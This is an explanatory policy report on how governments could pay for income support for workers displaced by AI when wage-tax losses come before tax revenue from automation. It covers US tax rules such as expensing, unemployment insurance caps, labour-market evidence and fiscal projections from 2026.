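# Paying for income support when automation job losses come before automation tax revenue

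## What is the timing gap between job losses and tax revenue?

Governments provide income support, such as unemployment benefits, to people who have lost their earnings, and some proposals would add a cash payment to everyone. In the United States and most other rich countries, the money comes largely from taxes on the wages of people still in work. If machines and software take over jobs quickly, a government collects less in wage taxes and owes more support at the same time, while taxes on the profits of automation may arrive years later or fall short. The problem is how to pay for support in the meantime.

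Suppose a claims processor in New Jersey earns $78,000 a year, or $1,500 a week, and loses the job when the employer hands the work to an AI system. Over the first four weeks, the federal government loses about $920 in employer and worker payroll taxes, which are taxes on wages that fund public pensions and health cover for older people. It also loses about $640 in income tax if the worker is single and has no other income. New Jersey loses some income tax and begins paying unemployment benefits, which it sets at 60 percent of the former weekly wage, up to $905 a week in 2026. This worker receives $900 a week, or $3,600 over the four weeks. Together, the two governments are about $5,000 worse off within a month, though the federal government later recovers a little by taxing the benefits as income.

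The employer saves about $84,000 a year, which is the wage plus its half of the payroll tax. Suppose the AI system costs nothing and the whole saving becomes profit. The 21 percent federal corporate tax would raise about $17,600 a year, less than the roughly $20,300 in payroll and income tax that the job used to yield. The firm owes the corporate tax only when it reports a profit, and deductions for new equipment, losses elsewhere in the business or price cuts can delay or eliminate the tax. Shareholders may owe some tax on dividends, and on gains when they sell. If the worker soon finds a similar job, the treasury collects wage taxes again as well as the corporate tax, so it ends up with more revenue than before.

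### Timing gap and permanent shortfall

The *timing gap* is the years in which automation has already raised support costs and reduced wage tax revenue but has not yet brought in enough new revenue to cover both. If the new revenue never covers both, the result is a *permanent shortfall*. Borrowing can cover a timing gap but not a permanent shortfall, because there would never be surplus revenue to repay the debt.

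A government that borrows to cover the gap needs a later surplus to repay the debt. In a hypothetical example, lost taxes and added support exceed new revenue by $100 billion in each of three years, and the government borrows the difference at 4 percent. It then owes about $312 billion. If new revenue afterwards exceeds costs by $40 billion a year, the government repays the debt in about ten years. If revenue only matches costs, the debt remains, and the government must find about $12 billion a year elsewhere to pay the interest. If revenue stays below costs, the government borrows more every year and owes interest on that as well.

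In the early years nobody can tell a temporary gap from a permanent one, because wage receipts fall and benefit claims rise in both cases. The best available evidence on which is likelier comes from simulations. In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a RAND study, Price and Suresh (2026) found that taxes on higher corporate profits from AI would not fully replace the lost taxes on labour. If a few firms own the technology and keep the savings as profit, the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If competition drives the price of AI down to its cost, there is little profit to tax, and falling prices could shrink receipts further. On these results, waiting under present law would end in a permanent shortfall, but legislators could change the law while they wait, so whether the shortfall is permanent depends partly on them. Price and Suresh also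 modelled a milder case, in which displaced workers find new jobs at similar pay. They estimated that the fiscal shock would then be equivalent to a recession and would pass as wages recovered, whatever happened to AI profits.

### How the United States raises its money

The federal government taxes wages through both the individual income tax and payroll taxes. It taxes company profits at a flat 21 percent. It taxes capital gains, the rise in value of shares and other assets, only when the owner sells. The top rate on those gains is 23.8 percent for most assets held over a year, compared with a top income tax rate of 37 percent on wages. It taxes consumption lightly, through customs duties and excise taxes on goods such as fuel and tobacco, while states levy sales taxes. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) gives receipts for the first ten months of fiscal 2026 (October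 2025 to September 2026).

| Source of federal revenue | Billions of dollars | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,369 | 52.8 |
| Payroll taxes and other social insurance | 1,523 | 34.0 |
| Corporate income taxes | 293 | 6.5 |
| Customs duties | 154 | 3.4 |
| Excise taxes | 85 | 1.9 |
| Estate and gift taxes | 34 | 0.8 |
| Other | 28 | 0.6 |

Capital gains have no separate line because they are taxed under the individual income tax, so the share of revenue that depends on work varies with how that first line is split. Price and Suresh count all of it as tax on labour income and arrive at 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024, which is too high because the line includes tax on investments. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, attribute about a fifth of individual income tax to business and investment income. They add the other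 four-fifths of the income tax, which brings in 49 percent of revenue, to payroll taxes, which bring in 36 percent, and estimate that about three-quarters of revenue comes from labour. Their figure still includes tax on pensions, which do not stop when someone loses a job, so the share immediately at risk is somewhat smaller.

The lost revenue also depends on which jobs go. Income tax rates rise with pay, and Price and Suresh point out that the best-paid work is concentrated in white-collar jobs, so losing those jobs would cost the treasury far more than losing the same number of low-paid ones.

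European governments rely much more on taxing consumption. Every member state of the European Union levies a value-added tax (VAT), which firms collect at each stage of production and the final buyer bears, and EU law sets a minimum standard rate of 15 percent. Displaced workers living on benefits still pay VAT, so its revenue holds up better than revenue from a tax on wages. Europe would still face the problem because its governments also raise large sums from social contributions on wages, and many pay benefits for longer than American states do. Germany normally pays 60 percent of former take-home pay, for up to a year for most workers. Compared with the United States, Europe would probably have steadier tax receipts but spend more on support.

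### How unemployment insurance works

Unemployment insurance is the main American programme for people who lose their jobs. The states run it under federal oversight and pay for the benefits themselves. In most states it replaces about half of the former wage, subject to a cap, for up to 26 weeks, according to *Unemployment Insurance*, a guide from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group. The average payment in February 2020, just before the pandemic, was about $387 a week.

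In some states, benefit caps leave better-paid workers with far less than half their old wage. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026) lists a cap of $275 a week in Alabama and a limit on total benefits of 14 times the weekly amount. With the same salary in Alabama, the New Jersey claims processor would get 18 percent of the old wage and at most $3,850 in all, compared with $23,400 over 26 weeks in New Jersey. North Carolina and Tennessee stop benefits after 12 weeks, according to CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* Federal law adds up to 13 weeks, and in some states up to 20, when a state's unemployment rate crosses a set level. A legal provision that starts a benefit automatically in this way is called a *trigger*. CBPP listed no state in which the trigger was on.

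Under present law, the extra cost of benefits for a displaced worker ends after about half a year, while the lost wage taxes continue for as long as the person is out of work. Once benefits end, the household bears most of the loss, and some of it moves to other programmes such as food aid. How much the government spends on support during the gap is therefore partly a political choice. Supporting displaced workers until automation revenue arrived would require years of payments and a programme that does not yet exist.

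States fund unemployment benefits mainly with a tax on employers, and an employer's rate generally rises after it lays people off. The tax is therefore one of the few that an automating firm faces early, but it is small. Alabama taxes only the first $8,000 of each worker's annual wage, at no more than 5.4 percent. A firm there owes at most $432 a year for each employee it keeps, so one that keeps few employees owes little.

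### Is AI displacing workers now?

At the end of 2026, the evidence of job losses from automation is mixed. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a nonprofit founded to help workers adapt to AI, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had kept to its 2005–2019 path, about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*, Axios). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. In other industries, the share barely changed.

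The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole shortfall, which could also reflect higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom. The estimate also depends on the line they drew through the years before the pandemic, and a flatter line would make the shortfall smaller. RAISE US is not a disinterested party either, since its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*), though it is hard to say which way that would bias the result.

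According to the two groups, the job losses came mostly from employers not hiring these people, rather than laying them off. A graduate who never gets a first job has no wage record, so cannot claim unemployment insurance. (For claims in 2025, New Jersey required at least 20 weeks of work paying $303 or more a week, or $15,200 in total earnings.) The government loses the wage taxes, but its spending on unemployment benefits does not rise. A government that watched only unemployment claims could therefore miss the early part of the gap.

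Payroll records give firmer evidence of an effect on young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. After controlling for firm-wide shocks, they found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than assisting workers, and they remained when the researchers excluded technology firms.

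*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude models. In occupations with heavy use, it found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. Employment could still have fallen among the youngest workers, because a fall in one age group can disappear in the average for a whole occupation. The two findings do differ on whether firms adjust through jobs or through pay. Edlich and Slok estimate the lost wages at a minimum of $28 billion a year. Payroll taxes on that sum would be about $4 billion, less than 0.3 percent of what those taxes raised in ten months of fiscal 2026.

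The evidence on graduates is just as unsettled. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, judged that new research linking college majors to jobs and earnings had strengthened the case for blaming AI, though the correction in technology hiring was still part of the explanation. A week later, Hale (2026), in *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*, covered a report that found AI was neither the primary nor the sole cause of graduate unemployment.

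The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has declined in recent decades, as Korinek and Lockwood note, and many economists expect AI to speed the decline. AI systems that spread after 2022 cannot be the main cause of a decline that began decades earlier, so the decline is weak evidence of AI's effects. It does mean that the wage tax base was already shrinking relative to national income before offices adopted AI.

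Federal accounts show no sign of a timing gap so far. Receipts reached a record $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026), and the larger deficit owed much to tariff refunds and interest. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) estimates that individual income and payroll taxes both brought in more in the first eight months of the year than a year earlier, while corporate income taxes brought in less. If all 1.5 million missing jobs had paid as well as the one in New Jersey, and none of the people concerned had found other work, the lost federal tax would be about $30 billion a year, under 1 percent of receipts. A large timing gap is still possible, but economists who model it, such as Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*,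 decline to put probabilities on their scenarios.

### Four ways to pay

Some disagree that cash is the right form of support. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, wants governments to aim for full employment and create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, Irwin and Brown report. Sperling would fund those jobs with revenue from AI-driven productivity gains, so his plan would face the same delay.

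Governments have four broad ways to handle that delay. One is *bridge borrowing*, which means taking on public debt to pay for support now and planning to repay it from later automation revenue. The United States would start from a weak position, with a deficit of $1.99 trillion, total debt above $40 trillion and debt service of $1.36 trillion a year.

A government could hold shares in AI companies through a *sovereign wealth fund*, a state-owned pool of financial assets. Share prices can rise on expected profits long before any tax on those profits is due. Korinek and Lockwood favour such funds because the returns would grow with AI's effect on the economy and stay modest if AI stalled. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic.) However, the government would need money at the start to buy the shares, unless companies handed them over.

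Governments can collect revenue earlier by taxing something that does not depend on firms reporting a profit. Korinek and Lockwood would shift the tax burden from wages towards consumption, including AI services that households buy, and leave machines and data centres untaxed for now.

Governments can also commit future revenue through a *pre-committed revenue claim*, which is a right to part of future automation income that a law or contract fixes before the income exists. The windfall clause is a similar but voluntary arrangement in which an AI company promises to share its gains widely if it achieves a transformative breakthrough. Signing one costs a company little today, but the government gets no cash until the windfall comes unless it can borrow against the promise.

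## Why would tax revenue arrive after the job losses?

Employers withhold wage taxes every payday and send them to the government soon after, so tax receipts fall almost as soon as a job is lost. Taxes on the gains from automation come later because a firm must first report a profit or a shareholder must sell shares, and the law lets both put this off for years. Some of the revenue never arrives, because some of the gains go to people, or take forms, that governments tax lightly or not at all.

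### Expensing and losses carried forward

The biggest delay in US law comes from *expensing* (known in tax law as 100 percent bonus depreciation), which lets a firm deduct the full cost of an investment from taxable profit in the year of purchase. Without it, a firm spreads the deduction over five years for computers and chip-making equipment and 39 years for an ordinary commercial building. In July 2025 Congress made expensing permanent for equipment with a write-off period of 20 years or less, so a data centre's chips and servers qualify but the building generally does not.

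Suppose a firm pays $100 million for a system that replaces $30 million of wages a year, or about 385 workers earning the New Jersey claims processor's $78,000 salary. The federal government loses about $4.6 million a year in payroll taxes and $3.2 million in income tax while those workers are out of work. The firm saves $32.3 million a year, including its share of the payroll tax. The example assumes that the system costs nothing to run, lasts at least six years and leaves sales unchanged. The table compares the lost wage taxes with the extra corporate tax, charged at 21 percent, in millions of dollars.

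| Year | Wage taxes lost | Extra corporate tax, five-year write-off | Extra corporate tax, expensing, firm with no other profit | Extra corporate tax, expensing, firm with large other profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 0 | −14.2 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Total (before rounding) | 46.7 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 19.7 |

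In year one, the firm with no other profit deducts $100 million from $32.3 million of savings, so it reports a loss of $67.7 million and owes no tax. American law lets it carry that loss forward indefinitely, but the loss can cancel at most 80 percent of taxable income in any later year. The firm therefore pays a little tax in years two and three, and the full amount only from year five.

A firm with large profits elsewhere can use the whole deduction at once. This cuts its tax bill by $14.2 million in year one. With the $7.8 million of lost wage taxes, the treasury is $22 million worse off that year. The system's cumulative effect on corporate tax revenue does not turn positive until year four.

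Over six years the corporate tax comes to the same $19.7 million in every case, so expensing by itself only delays the revenue. After that the firm pays $6.8 million a year, about $1 million less than the jobs used to yield in tax. That gap is permanent if none of the workers find other work. Only about 50 of the 385 would need to find similar jobs to close it, leaving aside the cost of benefits.

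Some companies have told their investors about delays of this length. *Well, That Was Fast* (2025), a tally by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a liberal research group, lists the energy company OneOK, which expected to pay no tax through 2028. MGM Resorts had forecast a tax bill of about $100 million for 2025 but later expected a refund of about the same size.

Carried-forward losses matter most for the companies that develop AI, because many spend heavily for years before they make a profit. A developer with $20 billion of past losses that starts to earn $10 billion a year would pay tax on only $2 billion of it each year. Its tax bill would be $420 million a year instead of $2.1 billion for two and a half years, until the losses ran out.

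### What has happened to corporate tax receipts

Corporate tax receipts fell by $78 billion, or 15 percent, from $530 billion in fiscal 2024 to $452 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CBO's final count, which uses the Treasury's year-end figures. ITEP gives $77 billion, from a CBO estimate made before the accounts closed, and Accounting Today's *Trump's tax cut delivers at least $65B windfall to corporations* gives $65 billion. Even the final figure overstates the 2025 law's effect, because extensions for firms in disaster areas had pushed $35 billion of 2023 payments into fiscal 2024. Without those payments, receipts would have fallen by about $43 billion, or 9 percent.

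Corporate tax receipts fell faster in fiscal 2026. CBO estimated that they totaled $210 billion from October to May, down from $298 billion a year earlier. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) reports that they were down $96 billion, or 25 percent, by mid-September. CBO had expected $404 billion for the whole year, a fall of about 11 percent. Corporate profits were rising during this time. Microsoft told investors in July that its current tax bill was $2.5 billion, down from $14.1 billion a year earlier.

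AI spending is a large part of the explanation. Goldman Sachs expects it to approach $600 billion in the United States in 2026, and most of the equipment qualifies for expensing. Nobody can yet say how large, because companies give little explanation with their quarterly tax payments and provide the detail only in their annual returns. Faler lists other causes: the Treasury loosened a minimum tax on big companies, many firms finished paying a one-time charge on overseas profits, and tariff payments and refunds distorted the figures.

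The 2025 law also caused a large one-off fall in revenue by letting firms deduct research costs at once, including costs left over from earlier years. Writing for the Tax Foundation, which favours lower taxes on investment, York estimates in *Here's Why Corporate Taxes May Appear Lower After the OBBBA* that this reduced revenue by $82 billion in 2025, out of $178 billion over ten years. Much of the current fall should therefore reverse without any new law.

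*After a summer of reorganizing public debt, the Treasury borrowed more* (Pringle, 2026) reported that total federal receipts still rose by $169 billion in fiscal 2026. The United States already has part of a timing gap, because tax on the profits of the AI build-out is arriving late, but the wage taxes that would fall with mass displacement are still growing.

### Does expensing only move the tax to later years?

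Defenders of expensing say that it changes when a company pays, not how much, as Michel argues in *Did 88 Corporations Really Pay No Income Tax on Billions of Profits?* The worked case supports this, since every column ends at $19.7 million. The government does lose interest by waiting. At 4 percent, switching from a five-year write-off to expensing costs it about $1.4 million on a $100 million machine, which is small compared with the sums in the table.

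The argument is weaker for the whole economy, because firms buy new machines every year. As long as investment grows, the upfront deductions on new machines exceed the deductions firms no longer have for older ones, so revenue stays delayed. If American firms spent $600 billion a year on five-year equipment and raised that by 20 percent each year, annual receipts would stay lower than under ordinary write-offs by about 5 percent of that year's spending, or $32 billion in the first such year. If spending levelled off, the loss would shrink to zero over five years. If spending fell, the treasury would collect more than under ordinary write-offs.

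Official estimates show the same pattern with slower growth. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), Congress's nonpartisan tax estimators, put the cost of permanent bonus depreciation at $362.7 billion over 2025–34. In *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*, written for the Tax Policy Center, Brosy (2025) adds $302 billion over the following fifteen years, assuming that investment grows in line with the economy. The average yearly cost therefore falls from about $36 billion to about $20 billion but does not reach zero. York's estimates start higher, at $66.3 billion in the first year, and fall to $21.5 billion by the tenth. York expects corporate revenue to "mostly recover" and to be close to its old path by 2035. A government would still have to pay benefits for most of a decade before that recovery.

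York also argues that expensing corrects a bias, since firms have always deducted wages at once and should be able to do the same with machines, and that the extra investment will raise growth. Brosy expects a smaller gain, estimating that expensing for equipment and research, together with looser limits on interest deductions, would raise GDP by 0.3 percent by 2035. Matthew Gardner of ITEP told Faler that AI companies would be building at this pace anyway, so the break mostly rewards them for decisions they had already made. If Gardner is right, the extra growth will not bring back much of the revenue lost on AI investment. Some Senate Democrats want to curb the break for data centres.

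Interest deductions lower the tax further, and the revenue lost to them does not come back later. A firm that borrows to buy equipment deducts the whole price at once and also deducts the interest. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that this amounts to a subsidy for debt-financed data centres. Brosy estimates that the 2025 law cut the effective tax rate on new debt-financed corporate investment by about 10 percentage points, roughly twice the cut for investment that shareholders finance.

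### Gains that nobody has sold, and the productivity J-curve

Much of the income from automation may never appear on a tax return as profit or dividends. It can instead raise share prices, and the United States taxes that gain only when the owner sells. Suppose an investor's AI shares rise from $10 million to $50 million. The investor owes nothing on the $40 million gain while holding the shares, and can borrow against them for living expenses. If the investor sells ten years later, the treasury collects up to $9.5 million then. The tax is only delayed if the investor eventually sells, and many rich shareholders have good reason not to.

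Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and this delays tax revenue. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a broadly useful technology needs large spending on things that accounts barely record as investment, such as new procedures, staff training and reorganised data. Measured productivity dips while firms pay for these changes and rises later, forming a J-shaped curve. The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay with electricity. Factories began to buy electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around them. Tax revenue follows the same pattern because firms deduct the cost of reorganising at once and report the extra profit years later.

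The J-curve opens a gap between job losses and tax revenue if employers cut staff or stop hiring because they expect gains that have not yet arrived. The missing white-collar jobs described earlier would fit that pattern, though AI may explain only some of them. If firms lay people off only once the new system works, the curve delays the job losses and the revenue together. Reorganising also takes workers, who pay wage taxes.

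### Revenue that never arrives

If the investor with $50 million of shares dies before selling, one of these delays becomes a permanent loss of income tax revenue. The law resets the purchase price to the shares' value on the day of death, a rule called *step-up in basis*, so heirs who sell at once owe no income tax on the $40 million gain. Estate tax may apply, but only to the part of an estate above $15 million per person in 2026.

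Income that moves from wages to profits also brings in less tax because most rich countries tax labour considerably more heavily than capital, as Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. In the United States, corporate tax and the top rate on what then reaches the shareholder together take almost 40 percent of a dollar of profit, well above what the claims processor and employer pay between them, but few profits bear both taxes in full. ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts, Corporate America Paid Less* calculates that 706 large companies paid 10.4 percent on $1.88 trillion of American profits in 2025. That rate reflects both delayed and permanent losses, because it compares tax paid with the profits companies report to investors. Expensing lowers it in a boom year even if the companies pay the rest later.

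Many shareholders also owe no tax on what they receive. Retirement accounts, pension funds, university endowments and foreign investors together own most American shares. Rosenthal and Austin, in *The Dwindling Taxable Share of U.S. Corporate Stock* (2016), estimated that taxable accounts held about 24 percent in 2015, down from about 84 percent in 1965. For most of the rest, the corporate tax is the only substantial American tax on the profit. (Holders of ordinary retirement accounts do pay income tax when they draw the money out, which makes that part a delay of decades.)

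Foreign ownership is a bigger problem outside the United States. If a Danish insurer replaces its claims staff with an American AI service, it deducts the fees from its Danish profit, and the AI company books the income abroad. Denmark loses the wage taxes and collects little in their place. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, add that income paid to foreign owners also escapes the home country's consumption taxes, because the owners spend it elsewhere.

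Sometimes the gain never becomes taxable income. If competition forces the insurer to pass on the whole saving as lower premiums once it has recovered the cost of the system, no extra profit remains to tax. The treasury still benefits indirectly, because customers spend what they save on other things, which creates sales and wages, and lower prices reduce what governments pay for their own purchases. In a country with a VAT, the tax lost on cheaper insurance is recovered when households spend the difference on other goods, provided those goods are taxed.

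### The arithmetic of the permanent loss

Bastani and colleagues set out the long-run budget in one equation, in which every term is a share of value added, the total income that the economy produces. In simpler letters than theirs:

*b* = *E* − *wL* − *k*(1 − *L*) − *c*(1 − *E*) − *r*

- *b* is the primary deficit, the government's deficit before interest on its debt.
- *E* is spending on public services such as health care and education.
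- *wL* is revenue from taxes on labour: the tax rate on labour income, *w*, times the labour share, *L*.
- *k*(1 − *L*) is revenue from taxes on capital: the rate *k* times the rest of income.
- *c*(1 − *E*) is revenue from taxes on consumption, which the government charges on private purchases only.
- *r* is everything else, meaning other taxes minus cash benefits and other spending.

If automation lowers the labour share and nothing else in the equation changes, the deficit grows by the fall in the labour share times the difference between the tax rates on labour and capital, *w* − *k*. With a rate of 40 percent on labour and 25 percent on capital, a five-point fall adds 0.75 percent of value added to the deficit. If tax rates stayed the same, public services would have to shrink as a share of the economy to offset this, though they could still grow in absolute terms. In the researchers'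 main scenario for the European Union, that share does not shrink, and the deficit rises by nearly one percent of value added.

The model has two limitations for studying how to pay for income support. It compares an economy before and after automation but omits the years between, so it describes a permanent shortfall rather than a timing gap. It also omits unemployment. Benefits are part of *r*, which the researchers hold constant as a share of the economy in their main results, though they acknowledge that the pressure would be greater if benefits for displaced workers grew faster. They also report a partial offset, because benefits tied to prices or wages grow more slowly than the economy and take up less of the budget over time.

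### Revenue that arrives early

Rising share prices can bring in tax revenue before anyone loses a job, because investors pay more for shares when they expect higher profits, and those who sell at a gain owe tax soon afterwards. Stock pay brings in tax even faster. When a technology company pays its staff in shares, the shares count as wages on the day employees receive them outright, at that day's price, and the company withholds income tax as it would from a salary. At private companies, employees often receive their shares outright only when the company goes public, so one public offering can produce a large tax payment in a single quarter.

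Federal income tax payments that employers do not withhold rose by $75 billion in the first eight months of fiscal 2026, according to CBO, offsetting most of the $88 billion fall in corporate receipts. These payments include tax on small-business and self-employment profits as well as investment gains, so a share boom explains only some of the rise. Stock pay also reduces corporate tax revenue later, because the company deducts the same amount from its taxable profit. A loss-making company that goes public adds that deduction to the losses it carries forward, which further postpones its corporate tax.

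California depends on such receipts more than any other large state. It taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, up to 13.3 percent, and many of the best-paid technology workers live there. In *The 2026-27 Budget* (2025), California's Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, reported that enthusiasm for AI had raised share prices and technology workers' pay, and therefore income tax collections, while the rest of the state's economy was weak. The state could not freely spend the extra money on new programmes, because its constitution directs a large part of any increase to schools and reserves, and the LAO still projected a deficit of nearly $18 billion. The LAO also warned that the stock market might be overheated.

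California had seen this kind of revenue fall a few years earlier, after the share boom of 2021. Income tax collections dropped by 25 percent in 2022–23, and the number of California companies going public dropped by more than 80 percent, the LAO reported in *The 2024-25 Budget* (2023). It estimated the resulting budget problem at $68 billion. Postponed tax deadlines hid the fall for months, so legislators passed a budget that assumed the money would come. Investors who sell at a loss can also deduct it from later gains, which holds down tax receipts even after share prices recover.

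A boom in AI shares could therefore pay for some income support in advance, but only if a government saved the tax revenue while prices were high. The revenue also goes to the places where shareholders and AI staff live, so a claims processor who loses a job in Alabama gets nothing from California's capital gains tax. Only the federal government taxes residents of both states.

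## How large could the gap be, and how long could it last?

In 2026, economists published several projections of how AI would affect public budgets. Most give results for ten or thirty years ahead, by which time a timing gap could have opened and closed. A simple example shows how a gap builds up year by year and gives a scale for judging the projections.

### An illustrative gap of $600 billion

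Suppose automation displaces 3 million Americans at the start of year one and none of them finds other work. The government pays each of them $30,000 a year in support and loses $20,000 a year in tax on each lost wage, so it is $150 billion a year worse off. No new revenue from automation arrives for three years, after which it rises by $50 billion a year. The figures are illustrative, not a forecast. The table is in billions of dollars and leaves out interest.

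| Year | Support and lost tax | New revenue | Shortfall | Shortfall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| 3 | 150 | 0 | 150 | 450 |
| 4 | 150 | 50 | 100 | 550 |
| 5 | 150 | 100 | 50 | 600 |
| 6 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 600 |

The gap closes in year six, after the government has had to find $600 billion from somewhere else.

The inputs are round numbers in line with the evidence. Three million people are about 2 percent of the American labour force. The lost tax is close to both the $20,300 a year that the New Jersey claims processor's job yielded and the average for all workers. Wenger's RAND brief, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026), attributes two-thirds of federal revenue to taxes on labour, below the 84 percent in RAND's August study. Two-thirds of the $5.6 trillion that CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects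 for fiscal 2026 is about $22,000 for each member of the labour force.

The level of support is the most arbitrary input, because no American programme pays displaced workers $30,000 a year for as long as they are out of work. The three-year delay is a simplified version of the effect of expensing. With expensing, a firm with no other profit paid no tax in its first year and did not pay the full tax until its fifth.

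### How much new revenue could arrive, and when

The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre that models federal policy, has estimated how AI could affect federal revenue in 2030. In its July 2026 rapid-growth scenario, GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year while the labour share of income falls, and revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion above the Congressional Budget Office's baseline, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Revenue barely changes in the slow-growth scenario. The rapid-growth gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, since profits yield less tax than wages, according to extracts in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026).

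The estimate covers only revenue and already allows for the shift from wages to profits, so it should be compared with the cost of support alone. At $30,000 each, $216 billion would support about 7 million people. New revenue could cover support by 2030 if growth is that fast and displacement stays well below 7 million, but slow growth would produce almost no new revenue. Slow growth with heavy displacement is the worst combination for a government, and it could happen if firms replaced workers with software that was only slightly cheaper. Even $216 billion would have other claims on it, because CBO expects a $2.2 trillion deficit in 2030.

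In *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, Brookings budget analyst Riedl (2026) shows how slowly revenue gains from AI build up. If AI adds one percentage point to productivity growth every year, about as much as the technology boom of the late 1990s did, federal revenue would be $143 billion higher in 2028 and $834 billion higher in 2036.

Riedl does count displacement, estimating that it would consume 15 to 40 percent of the new revenue, or more than all of it if Congress also paid everyone at least $3,000 a year. But a cost set as a percentage of revenue is small whenever revenue is small, so this method cannot show a timing gap unless the percentage exceeds 100. In Riedl's mass-layoff scenario, 2 million to 3 million people are out of work at a time. At the example's $50,000 per person, supporting 3 million would cost $150 billion a year, slightly more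 than all the new revenue in 2028.

Other estimates of the gain are much smaller. Third Way, a centrist think tank in Washington, reports an estimate that AI would raise GDP by about 1.9 percent by 2035 and lower federal debt by roughly $435 billion. That $435 billion would cover less than three years of the costs in the example.

The official forecasts also already include some of the gain. CBO assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage point a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, over the coming decade. CBO (2024) estimated that productivity growth 0.1 point slower than forecast would widen the annual deficit by $71 billion in the tenth year. If faster growth narrows the deficit about as much as slower growth widens it, the baseline includes an AI benefit of around that size, which is not available to fund new spending.

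### What changes when projections count support

The Budget Lab's earlier projection, from May 2026, includes support. Its economists took the median forecast from a survey of economists, technologists and others, in which productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) gives the resulting federal debt in 2035:

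| Case | Debt in 2035 (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|
| No AI productivity surge | 118 |
| Surge with full employment | 100 |
| Surge, displaced workers, support of about $5,500 a person a year | 108 |
| Surge, displaced workers, support of about $42,000 a person a year | 112 |

The lower payment, $5,500, is roughly what the government now spends per unemployed worker, and the higher one is what it spends per retiree. Raising support from the lower payment to the higher one adds about four points of GDP to the debt, so the lower payment itself probably accounts for only about half a point. Displacement adds nearly eight points even with the lower payment, so most of that increase must come from lost output and lost taxes, which the government would face at either level of support.

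The headline of Angelo (2026), *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis*, is misleading because it makes the cure depend on Washington abandoning displaced workers. In the case where debt holds steady, workers move to new jobs, so few need support. If they do not move, cutting off all support would lower the debt only from 108 percent to a little over 107.

Third Way reports smaller gains than Axios from what appears to be the same Yale work. According to Third Way, the annual deficit improves by 1.6 percent of GDP with favourable productivity growth and by 0.8 percent with displacement and support, while Axios reports an improvement of 2.5 percent with full employment. The figures would be compatible if Third Way leaves out the interest savings. In both accounts, displacement removes a large part of the gain.

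Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, modelled a larger shock over ten years. A once-in-a-generation rise in productivity cuts the 2036 deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent, but effects particular to AI could offset more than half of that gain. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, describes a disruptive scenario in which, by 2036, about 6 million fewer people work and millions more are enrolled in programmes such as food aid and disability benefits. There are also 3 million more people of retirement age, because AI improves medicine. The remaining gain is about $1 trillion a year or less. Giving each of the 6 million $30,000 a year would cost $180 billion annually, which that gain would still cover, so on these figures the difficulty is paying for support in the years before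 2036.

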